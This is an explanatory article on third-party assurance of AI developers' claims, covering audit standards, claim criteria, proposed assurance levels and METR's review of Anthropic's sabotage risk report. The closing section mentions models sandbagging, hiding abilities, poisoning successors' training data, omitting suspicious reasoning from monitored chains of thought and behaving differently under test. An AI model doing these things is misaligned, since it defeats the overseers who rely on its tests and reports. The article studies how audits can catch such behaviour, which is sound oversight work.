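# Independent verification of claims about AI systems: levels of assurance and their limits

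## What an assurance engagement is and what its levels mean

In an assurance engagement, an independent examiner tests someone else's claim and gives a written conclusion on it, so that a third party can decide how far to rely on the claim. The best-known example is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Accountants do similar work on sustainability reports, compliance with laws and the security of computer systems, and some now offer it for artificial intelligence. AI developers make many claims that outsiders care about, such as that a model meets a stated standard of performance, that it lacks a certain dangerous ability, or that staff apply certain safeguards before each release.

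What a developer publishes is rarely enough to settle such a claim. Developers seldom let outsiders check whether their proprietary software is reliable and secure, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, an article on accountants as evaluators of AI. European Union law on the yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines gives an idea of how much stays out of public view. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), a platform must give its auditor a description of its internal controls with present and past measurements, any analysis it has made of its own risks, and an explanation of how its algorithms interact. The auditor also gets access to staff, premises, testing environments and personal data. Publishing much of this would expose trade secrets or compromise users' privacy, and most readers could not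 interpret it anyway. An examiner with the necessary expertise can read the confidential material and publish only a conclusion.

### The parts of an engagement

International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 is the general international framework for assurance on almost anything other than historical financial information. Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined; for an AI claim this is usually the developer. The examiner, whom the standard calls the practitioner, gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The intended users are the people who will rely on the report, such as customers, insurers or a regulator, and they must include someone other than the responsible party. One organisation can fill several roles.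 A developer often builds the system, measures its performance and hires the examiner, though a legislature or the intended users can hire the examiner instead.

Suppose a developer states that its model refused at least 99% of requests for help with making a weapon during one quarter. The model's behaviour is the subject matter. The criteria for measuring it define which requests count, what counts as a refusal, and which model version and dates are covered. The claim is the result of applying those criteria to the behaviour.

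Different criteria can give different results for the same behaviour. In the IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. The reader therefore needs to know the criteria as well as the conclusion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its *AT Section 101* says that examiners should decline the work when the criteria are so vague that competent people applying them would not ordinarily get similar measurements. Offering a lower level of assurance does not solve this problem, because it makes the check less thorough without making the criteria any clearer.

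Evidence is the information the examiner uses to reach the conclusion, and it has to be adequate in quantity and quality. The examiner states the conclusion in a written report, along with the criteria, the level of assurance, a summary of the work and a date.

In the weapons example, the developer did the measuring and the examiner checks the result, which the IAASB calls an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the examiner measures the subject matter and presents the result. Outside testing of AI models is often closer to a direct engagement, since the tester runs its own experiments and reports its own numbers. ISAE 3000 allows for direct engagements, but its detailed requirements are written for attestation engagements, so an examiner doing direct work has to adapt them.

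### Materiality

An examiner assesses whether a claim contains a material misstatement, not whether it is exactly correct. A misstatement is a difference between the claim and what a proper measurement against the criteria would have shown, and omissions count. The IAASB treats a misstatement as material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with others, to influence the intended users' decisions.

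Most readers would care if the true refusal rate in the example was 90%, but many would not if it was 98.9%. Even a small difference can matter, though. If a contract or law sets 99% as the minimum, the difference between 99% and 98.9% may decide whether the developer has complied. The IAASB lists deviation from a threshold among the factors an examiner should weigh, along with the number of people affected and whether the misstatement was intentional. A deliberate misstatement meant to mislead is fraud rather than error.

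An examiner who looks only for misstatements that are material on their own may miss ten minor ones that together make the claim false, so the IAASB suggests planning the work around an amount below the materiality threshold.

The European Commission defines the materiality threshold slightly differently from the IAASB, as the point beyond which deviations would reasonably affect the audit's findings and opinions, rather than the reader's decisions. The Commission's definition of a misstatement suits AI well because it includes omissions and errors in the testing environment that the company provides. Under this definition, a developer that gives the auditor a test version with stronger filters than the public version has made a misstatement, even if every document it handed over is accurate.

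### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the examiner reduces the risk of endorsing a materially false claim to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on the claim. For *limited assurance*, the examiner accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. Limited assurance must still be likely to raise the intended users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

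The IAASB keeps materiality the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because it depends on what readers need to know. Limited assurance therefore does not tolerate larger misstatements, although people sometimes think it does. The difference is that the examiner is more likely to miss a material misstatement in a limited assurance engagement.

The work differs as follows under ISAE 3000:

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
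| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Identify and assess the risks of material misstatement | Identify the areas where a material misstatement is likely |
| The developer's controls over how it prepared the claim | Evaluate their design and confirm, by more than asking staff, that they exist; test whether they work if the examiner relies on them or cannot get enough evidence otherwise | Consider the process behind the claim; often no testing of controls |
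| Items to check | More items, and more kinds of procedure | Fewer of either |
| Comparisons with expected figures | Expectations precise enough to reveal a material misstatement | Expectations about the direction of a trend may be enough |
| Evidence that casts doubt on the claim | Revise the risk assessment and change the planned work | Do more work until it is clear whether the claim is materially wrong |
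| Form of the conclusion | Positive: "in our opinion", the claim is fairly stated | Negative: "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise |

For the refusal claim, an examiner giving limited assurance might interview the team that ran the tests, compare the 99% with the figures for earlier quarters, and read a small sample of the model's answers. For reasonable assurance, the examiner would probably also check who could alter the scores, rerun part of the test independently, read many more answers, and trace the results to the model version in the claim. If an examiner giving only limited assurance learned from the interviews that someone had dropped 200 awkward requests from the test set, the examiner would still have to investigate further.

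Readers can easily read too much into the negative wording of a limited assurance conclusion. An examiner can write "nothing has come to our attention" after a brief search or a long one, and the statement is only as reliable as the search. The IAASB acknowledges that limited assurance ranges from just above the minimum to just below reasonable assurance. It therefore requires the examiner to say in the report that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance would have been, and expects a more detailed summary of the work than at the higher level. Two limited assurance reports with identical conclusions can deserve quite different degrees of trust, and readers can use the summaries to tell them apart.

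Neither level corresponds to a percentage. The IAASB holds that one cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance, and leaves it to professional judgment. The standard gives no basis for equating "reasonable assurance" with 95% confidence. An examiner can calculate a confidence level for one sample of test results, but the conclusion on the claim also depends on interviews, records and an assessment of controls, which have no statistical margin of error.

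American standards use different names for much the same two levels. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) calls reasonable assurance work an *examination* and limited assurance work a *review*. An examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, as the Center for Audit Quality (2022), an industry body, told the PCAOB. The PCAOB calls the two levels high and moderate. Under its standards, a review generally involves asking questions and comparing figures. An examination adds what the PCAOB calls search and verification, which means inspecting things, observing them, and confirming facts with outsiders.

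That method of review works less well when the claim contains no figures, as with a developer's statement that two people approve every release. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) explains that, under the AICPA's draft revision of its standards, questions alone cannot support limited assurance, and the examiner must use another procedure where comparing figures is impracticable. If adopted, the revision will apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

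The revision has also brought out a disagreement over how much work a review may involve. The AICPA proposed a standard for reviews of sustainability information that would require considerably more than questions and comparisons. The US Government Accountability Office, which sets the standards for government auditing, objected. GAO (2026) wrote that readers might believe this kind of review gives more assurance than other reviews, and that anyone who needs more than a review should commission an examination. The objection is hard to reconcile with the wide range that the IAASB allows, but it is relevant to AI. Few readers of a report on a language model will know what a review normally involves, and a level that means different things for different subjects would be hard for them to use.

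### Work that resembles assurance

In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, the client and the examiner agree on a list of steps in advance, and the examiner carries them out and reports the results. For example, they might agree that the examiner will send the model 500 specified requests and count the refusals. The examiner might then report that the model refused 494, but would not conclude whether the developer's claim of a 99% refusal rate is true. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the parties who agreed to the steps are responsible for whether they are sufficient, and the examiner gives neither an opinion nor negative assurance. In an assurance engagement, the examiner is responsible for choosing sufficient procedures and may have to add more if the results are surprising.

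The arrangement is reasonable when the readers know what they want to find out, but it misleads a reader who had no part in choosing the 500 requests and treats the count as a conclusion about the model. Partly for this reason, the PCAOB restricts the use of such reports to the parties who agreed to the procedures.

To certify a management system, a certifier checks whether an organisation runs its processes as a published standard requires. For AI, that standard is usually ISO/IEC 42001, a framework for governing how an organisation develops and maintains its systems. A certificate is some evidence that the developer has procedures for testing its models, but it does not show how often a particular model refuses a particular kind of request.

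A test or evaluation, such as a benchmark, is a measurement. The European Commission treats a test as one audit method among several, which seems right. Before relying on a score, an examiner has to check whether the test covered the system the claim is about, whether it fits the criteria, and whether other evidence contradicts the score.

A report's title is a poor guide to which of these services it describes. The Center for Audit Quality notes that when a contract calls for an "audit", the parties may agree that a list of procedures is enough. Caseware, an audit software company, avoids the word "assurance" and uses "evaluation report" instead, because "assurance" is a regulated term in many places, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the company told the Journal of Accountancy. The paragraph stating the report's conclusion, if it has one, is more informative than the title.

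### Why assurance is never absolute

Even reasonable assurance, the higher level, can end in a wrong conclusion. The European Commission describes it as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that the audit has not missed a misstatement. The IAASB considers it very rarely possible, or worth the cost, to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to zero.

An examiner reads only some of the records and tries only some of the inputs. An examiner could in principle check all of a company's invoices, but could not try every request that a person might type into a language model.

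Controls have inherent limits. A rule that two people must approve each release fails if one of them approves without looking. The IAASB also warns that a finding that controls were effective in the past does not apply to later periods, because conditions change and compliance may decline.

Much of the evidence supports a claim without proving it. If an engineer says that the team ran the tests on the released model, the engineer may be right, mistaken or lying. The PCAOB presumes that evidence from independent outside sources is stronger than evidence from within the company, and that what examiners observe directly is more persuasive than what they learn second-hand. Even a test that the examiner runs in person shows only how the model behaved on that occasion, and the claim usually covers more.

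Examiners must use judgment at every stage, and two competent examiners can decide differently about how many answers to read, whether a partial answer counts as a refusal, or whether an odd result deserves another week of work.

Some subjects are also harder to measure than others. The PCAOB, for example, expects a wider range of reasonable estimates for forecasts than for hard data such as past investment returns. Among claims about AI, a refusal rate on a fixed set of requests is close to hard data, but a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much further from it, because testers who fail to draw out the ability may not have tried hard enough. A larger testing budget reduces that doubt but doesn't remove it.

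## Stating the claim so that it can be examined

An examiner cannot test the claim "our model is safe". The developer has not said which model it means, which harms it has in mind or what level of risk is acceptable, so no test result could contradict the claim. If the parties cannot agree on a more precise claim, the examiner should ordinarily decline the work.

Developers' published safety policies contain a lot of vague wording. Twelve companies have issued frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable",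 and most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. An examiner could hardly find that a developer had broken a promise to pause "as appropriate", because almost any decision would be consistent with it.

"Our assistant refuses harmful requests" is a less extreme case. Two examiners could both test it correctly and reach opposite conclusions, even though most readers would think they understood the claim.

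### What would verify the claim

How to reword a claim depends on what evidence could show it to be false.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would verify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | "The model answers 95% of tax questions correctly" | Measurement on a sample of such questions |
| Absence of an ability | "The model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon" | Determined attempts to draw out the ability, with safeguards off |
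| Working of a safeguard | "Our filters block requests for that help" | Attempts to get past the filters in the system people use |
| Following a process | "We evaluate every model before release" | Dated records, interviews, observation |
| Acceptable risk | "The remaining risk is acceptable" | A limit set in advance, and evidence that the risk is below it |

Performance claims are the easiest to examine, because a sample contains both successes and failures. Claims that an ability is absent are harder, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to find it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, concluded in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In an earlier review, the company admitted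 that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. A testable ability claim would therefore specify the testers' skills, tools and time. "Five specialists could not get this help from the model in four weeks" is weaker than "the model cannot help", but an examiner can check it.

The ability also needs a definition. One of Anthropic's thresholds referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 the company specified the first meaning. The difference is large. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate means roughly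 an 81-fold gain. The threshold still requires some judgment, because automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

Anthropic's plans for its safeguards include filters at least as robust as its original ones. This gives an examiner a baseline but no measure of robustness. "Robust" could refer to the share of attacks the filters block or to the hours an expert needs to get past them, and a new filter might do better on one and worse on the other.

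Process claims are often simple to check. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, which anyone with the dates could confirm. But the dates don't show whether the evaluations were any good. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue for examining processes and outcomes together, and find that few existing methods do so.

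Judgments that a risk is acceptable are the hardest to examine. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but concedes that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment is. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Under that approach, a model could become acceptable because a rival had released a riskier one. If the developer has stated a limit in terms of probability and severity, an examiner can compare the judgment with that limit. Otherwise, the examiner can only check the facts behind the judgment, and auditors disagree about whether they can give reasonable assurance on qualitative duties of this kind.

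### Suitable criteria

The IAASB expects criteria to have five characteristics, and each of them can cause trouble for the claim about refusals.

*Relevant* criteria produce information that helps the intended users decide. A school choosing an assistant for its pupils may worry mainly about conversations on self-harm, so a refusal rate for weapons requests would not help it much.

*Complete* criteria include everything that could reasonably change those decisions. If every test request is a single message in English, the result does not cover people who write in other languages or who persist with a request over a long conversation.

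*Reliable* criteria lead different examiners to reasonably consistent results. Suppose the assistant declines to give a recipe for an explosive but lists the ingredients. Without a rule for partial answers, one examiner will count this as a refusal and another as a failure. Using a precise number does not guarantee reliability either. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for further growth in its models, but the company later reported that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques.

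*Neutral* criteria are free from bias. A developer that takes its test requests from the collection it used to train its filters will probably get a flattering result.

*Understandable* criteria make sense to the intended users. For example, Anthropic calls one group of its safeguards "ASL-3 protections", a term that customers are unlikely to understand unless they have read the definition.

Users also need access to the criteria. For AI, publishing the test requests is a problem because a developer could train its model on them and attackers could study them. One solution is to publish the topics, the scoring rules and how the requests were selected, but keep the requests secret.

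Accounting standards provide established criteria for company accountants. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process. Nothing comparable exists for "safe" AI. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of the auditing field that found the available standards minimal at best. A later study found that auditors were converging on the EU's AI Act and a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, but Kim and colleagues consider both quite broad.

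Someone therefore has to write criteria for the specific engagement, and often the developer does. The IAASB would like the intended users to confirm that these criteria suit them, and it requires the report to warn that the results may not be suitable for other purposes. It also considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the users helped choose the criteria, which seems especially important when the developer would otherwise set the criteria for judging its own claims.

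### Criteria taken from a law or a developer's policy

Examiners can sometimes derive criteria from existing rules. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose a method modeled on financial auditing. In their "criterion audit", an independent outside auditor determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor breaks the requirements down into conditions that evidence can confirm or refute, and the system complies only if it meets all of them. Lam and colleagues want auditors to have standard training and accreditation, and they want the criteria and at least some of the results to be public.

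The auditor first learns how the system works. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor checks whether the documents are truthful, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a finding on each criterion and an overall opinion, and the system receives a certificate stating the outcome.

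Lam and colleagues applied the method to a New York City law that requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The only analysis the law explicitly requires is a comparison of the tool's results for candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. They derived eight criteria for this comparison, which include a requirement that the company justify what it counts as a good outcome, since interview rates and job offer rates may give different results. They added three criteria on who in the company is accountable for bias and three on its risk assessment, arguing that an auditor cannot judge the rigour of the comparison without this context. Their argument is plausible, but the added criteria mean that a company could fail the audit over something the law does not mention. Auditors also cannot fix a weakness in the law itself, which allows companies to use a tool even if it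 fails the audit.

Under these criteria, the auditor checks the developer's tests and does not run new ones. Lam and five colleagues, who all work for a company that sells these audits, argue that auditors who do their own testing may lack the distance to judge it impartially. Checking documents is also an efficient way to audit many systems. The approach is weak for claims that a system lacks an ability, because the records can be complete and truthful even if the developer made a poor attempt to find it. Claims about abilities therefore need independent tests that use different methods from the developer's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes testing safety claims in this way from confirming a developer's own assessment.

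A developer's own safety framework can also supply the criteria. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an outsider assesses whether the company follows its framework. In an adequacy review, the reviewer assesses whether the framework, and how the company carries it out, are good enough to deal with the risks.

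A compliance reviewer can grade the commitments as written, but vague ones leave a lot of room for interpretation. The alternative is to translate them into something easier to check. Homewood and colleagues give the example of an objective to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after release. Their controls include appointing two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each control "yes" or "no". For a commitment to forecast dangerous abilities, they instead use a five-level maturity scale. At the lowest level, the company does little or no forecasting. At the third, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently and uses the results in management decisions.

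Commitments are easier to check when they are written as lists of specific actions, such as meetings, but they can lose some of their purpose. Staff could hold every meeting on the list and still have an inaccurate safety case.

The result of a compliance review also depends on how much the company promised. In the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's framework came first with 34% and Cohere's last with 8%. The scores measure the companies' written commitments, not how well they carry them out, so they cover only part of what an adequacy review would. But they show that two companies could pass compliance reviews after promising very different things. A company can also change its promises. After missing its three-month deadline for evaluations by three days, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. The same delay would not breach the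 new rule, and only an adequacy review would consider whether six months is too long.

### Model, system or company

The examiner also has to know whether the claim is about a model, a configured system or a company. The configured system is what people actually use: the model together with its standing instructions, filters and tools. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of abstraction errors, in which people take a correct finding about one part as a finding about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

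- *Portfolio blindness*: An examiner finds that the public chatbot is well controlled. Meanwhile, one large customer has a version with weaker filters, and the developer's staff use another with wider permissions.
- *Configuration drift*: An examiner tests the assistant in March. In April the developer adds web search and relaxes a filter. The model is the same, but the March results no longer describe the product.
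- *Safe parts in an unsafe assembly*: A model refuses to carry out a cyberattack when someone asks for one outright. An attacker's program then splits the attack into innocent-looking tasks, sends each in a separate conversation and combines the answers.
- *Mismatched security boundaries*: A developer monitors its public service closely but stores the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters.

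The mistake can also make a system look worse than it is, since a model with worrying abilities can pose little risk if strong controls are in place.

Examiners outside AI can also be shown only part of a company's work. In an example from the IAASB, an examiner hired to report on a company's successful environmental programmes should consider whether the company has more significant programmes with worse results.

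Brundage and colleagues conclude that the most important level to examine is the company as a whole, including its models and systems, computing hardware and governance. They include hardware partly because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be running something the examiner does not know about. Their argument is convincing for claims about a company's overall risk. But they acknowledge that researchers have yet to develop a standard way of combining all this evidence, and until they do, two examiners could easily reach different conclusions about the same company. A claim about a single product is easier to test, and does no harm if the report lists the assumptions needed to extend it to the company.

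### Rewriting the claim about refusals

The claim "our assistant refuses harmful requests" is still the developer's, so the developer has to agree to any new wording. The developer also needs its own reasonable basis for the claim, and under the IAASB's standard it cannot use the examiner's report as that basis.

"Our assistant" is ambiguous if the developer offers it through an app, a website and a programming interface whose filters differ. The developer should pick one of these and list its model version, instructions, filters and tools. The claim then becomes *the deployed configuration refuses harmful requests*.

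The claim should specify which requests count as "harmful requests". Requests from real users reflect ordinary use but may include few skilled attacks, while requests written by experts to defeat the filters include more of those attacks but are less typical of ordinary use. Whichever the parties choose, they should define the set by topic, language, conversation length and method of attack. The examiner should then draw from the set at random, because a hand-picked selection is poor evidence about the rest. The claim then becomes *the deployed configuration refuses requests drawn from a defined set*.

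Counting how often the assistant complies is better than counting how often it refuses, since a muddled reply may do neither. The scoring rule might treat any answer that gives usable help towards the harm as compliance, even if it includes a warning. The rule should also cover repeated attempts, because a language model can respond differently to the same request.

If "refuses" means that the assistant refuses every such request, a single lapse makes the claim false. The parties therefore need a tolerable failure rate, and in this example they choose 1%. The rate should depend on what the intended users can accept, not on what the developer expects to achieve. The number of requests the examiner must then try is a separate statistical problem.

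Finally, the claim needs a date or a period, and the AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016) allows either. Customers who use the assistant all summer need more than the result from one day in July, so the final version is that *from July 1 to September 30, the deployed configuration complied with under 1% of requests drawn from the defined set*. To support it, the examiner has to test throughout the period and use technical checks to confirm that the tested configuration was the one in use.

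The new claim is much narrower than the original. The IAASB lets an examiner report on one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, but the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. The 1% rate counts all failures equally, so the assistant could meet it while answering the most dangerous requests in the set, as long as those were rare. The total number of failures could also be large. If people sent a million such requests over the summer, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 harmful answers.

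The rate also understates the risk from persistent attackers. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The claim does not cover attack methods invented later, the developer's other products or theft of the model. Nor does it cover usefulness, since an assistant that refused every request would satisfy it.

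## Choosing the level of assurance

The reworded claim about refusals specifies what an examiner should test, but not how thoroughly. The examiner could send the assistant a few thousand requests from outside and take the developer's word for everything else, or could spend months inside the company confirming that customers received the configuration described in the claim. ISAE 3000 describes this difference with two levels, limited and reasonable assurance. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the best available.

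### The four levels

Each AAL combines a length of engagement, a depth of access and a set of methods. With *black-box* access, the examiner sees only a model's inputs and outputs. *White-box* access also lets the examiner study the model's weights and internal workings, and *gray-box* access is somewhere between the two.

The table condenses the descriptions by Brundage and colleagues. Access is cumulative, so each level includes the access of the levels below it.

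| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box: several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gray-box: samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety cases, staff in several departments | White-box: all models, training data, internal messages about safety, any process or decision | Tamper-evident logs; physical sites and staff at short notice |
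| Methods | The examiner's own tests for dangerous abilities; some attacks on the safeguards; interviews about who is responsible for what | Repeating some of the developer's tests; longer attacks; checking that the tested model is the one in use; comparing decisions with policy | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification tools |
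| Sample conclusion | Three weeks of testing produced no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The developer's ability tests gave the same results when repeated, and staff followed the release procedure | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion |
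| Can detect | Abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in cryptography |
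| Taken on trust | Most of what the company says | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That well-studied cryptography is sound |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Forecast of feasibility | Already feasible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

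For the refusal claim, an AAL-1 examiner would write a set of attacks, run them through the developer's programming interface for a few weeks, and read whatever the developer supplied about its filters. The only evidence that customers had the same filters all summer would be a *written representation*, a formal statement by the developer's staff. At AAL-2, the examiner would check this directly, repeat part of the developer's testing, and look at who changed the filters and when. An AAL-3 examiner would monitor the configuration throughout and could ask about every other version of the assistant. At AAL-4, the examiner would consider that the developer might be deliberately showing a better-behaved assistant than customers got, and would use hardware checks and cryptographic records that don't depend on the developer's honesty.

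Examiners at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes but are unlikely to find a competent, deliberate lie. Brundage and colleagues would not expect even AAL-3 to satisfy someone who believes that the company will exploit every chance to cheat, at least when the stakes are very high. They drew on the verification of arms control treaties for AAL-4, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need that level to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

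A high level does not mean that a company is safe. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. This group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. They leave open who should have AAL-3 or AAL-4, because in January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

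### How the levels compare with older scales

The names are confusing for anyone who knows accounting standards. The PCAOB uses "moderate" for the lower of its two levels, which ISAE 3000 calls "limited". In the AAL scheme, limited and moderate are separate levels. An American accountant could therefore mistake a moderate (AAL-2) report for the equivalent of a review, even though the AAL-2 examiner has spent months gathering direct evidence.

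The scales also differ in what changes between levels. Under ISAE 3000, only the work changes, not the claim. As the AAL rises, the subject usually widens as well, from one system at AAL-1 to everything the company does at AAL-3. The sample conclusions in the table are about four different claims, so they are a poor guide to how much more confidence each level would give in any one claim.

This makes it hard to convert one scale into the other. AAL-3 seems closest to reasonable assurance on a claim about a whole company, because it is meant to produce conclusions that are very likely true and to uncover most concealment. But an examiner could probably reach reasonable assurance on a single narrow claim in a few months, without the years of access that AAL-3 requires.

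Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they include it because it still provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. That is a good reason to do the work but a weaker reason to call it an audit, because a customer who hears that a model has passed an audit will probably think of the yearly audit of accounts, which gives reasonable assurance.

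How far AAL-1 falls short depends on the type of claim. To check a claim about abilities, the examiner runs independent tests, which is more than an accountant normally does in a review. To check a claim about procedures, the examiner mostly reads what the company provides and interviews key staff about reporting lines, which is closer to an ordinary review.

None of the AALs has a stated probability of error. The IAASB does not give one for its levels either, but a four-step scale looks more precise than a two-step one, and readers may assume that someone has measured the steps. Brundage and colleagues instead list the kinds of error that each level leaves open. This is probably the most that anyone can offer at present, since estimating a probability would require many past audits whose conclusions later proved right or wrong. But an insurer cannot price a policy from such a list, and nobody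 knows whether moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 halves the risk of a wrong conclusion or barely reduces it. Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund independent analysis of audit quality, which might eventually provide some estimates.

Engineers have been grading assurance for longer. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). At EAL1, the evaluator tests whether the security functions behave as their documentation describes. At EAL4, the evaluator also studies the design and a sample of the source code, and checks how the developer controls changes. At EAL7, the developer must support the design with mathematical proofs.

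Before a Common Criteria evaluation, the vendor writes a document called a security target, which identifies the product version, the threats and the security functions. The EAL describes only how thoroughly the evaluator checked the product against that document. For example, Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002, but against requirements that assumed well-managed and non-hostile users, so the certificate was little evidence that the system could withstand determined attackers on the internet. An AAL is likewise incomplete without the exact wording of the claim.

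The Common Criteria lets vendors combine requirements from different levels. A vendor can choose EAL4 and add a tougher search for vulnerabilities, which is usually written as EAL4+. The AAL scheme has no equivalent. Its levels raise duration, access, scope and resistance to deception together, so it has no clear place for a short, in-depth engagement or one that monitors a single product for years.

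The argument about abstraction errors partly answers this, since it implies that an examiner needs breadth as well as depth. Brundage and colleagues also present the access in their table as typical rather than fixed. Neither point helps a customer who wants to know about only one product. A report could avoid most of the problem by separately stating the duration, access, scope and assumptions about honesty alongside the level.

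The AALs suit AI better than the Common Criteria in one respect. They grade how well the audit would hold up if the developer were the adversary, which matters when the developer controls most of the evidence. The Common Criteria instead grades the strength of the attackers that a product must resist, from basic to high.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, count a METR review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) made this claim after examining nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data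 of its successors.

METR began work on August 20, 2025 and published its findings on October 28. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of its own internal review and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on. Two of these were that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability and that the model had shown no signs of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on tests.

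The reviewers tried to test the written representations the company made in response to the checklist. They asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that any misrepresentation might show up as an inconsistency. They managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

A follow-up question proved more useful. Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out, and people who monitor the reasoning will then miss it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing in the review suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but an examiner who had accepted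 its first answer as evidence would have relied on a mistake.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that the model could be pursuing bad aims almost by instinct, without writing any of this down. It also thought Anthropic had understated *evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently. Neither point changed the overall conclusion, partly because the model had limited abilities. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in response to the draft.

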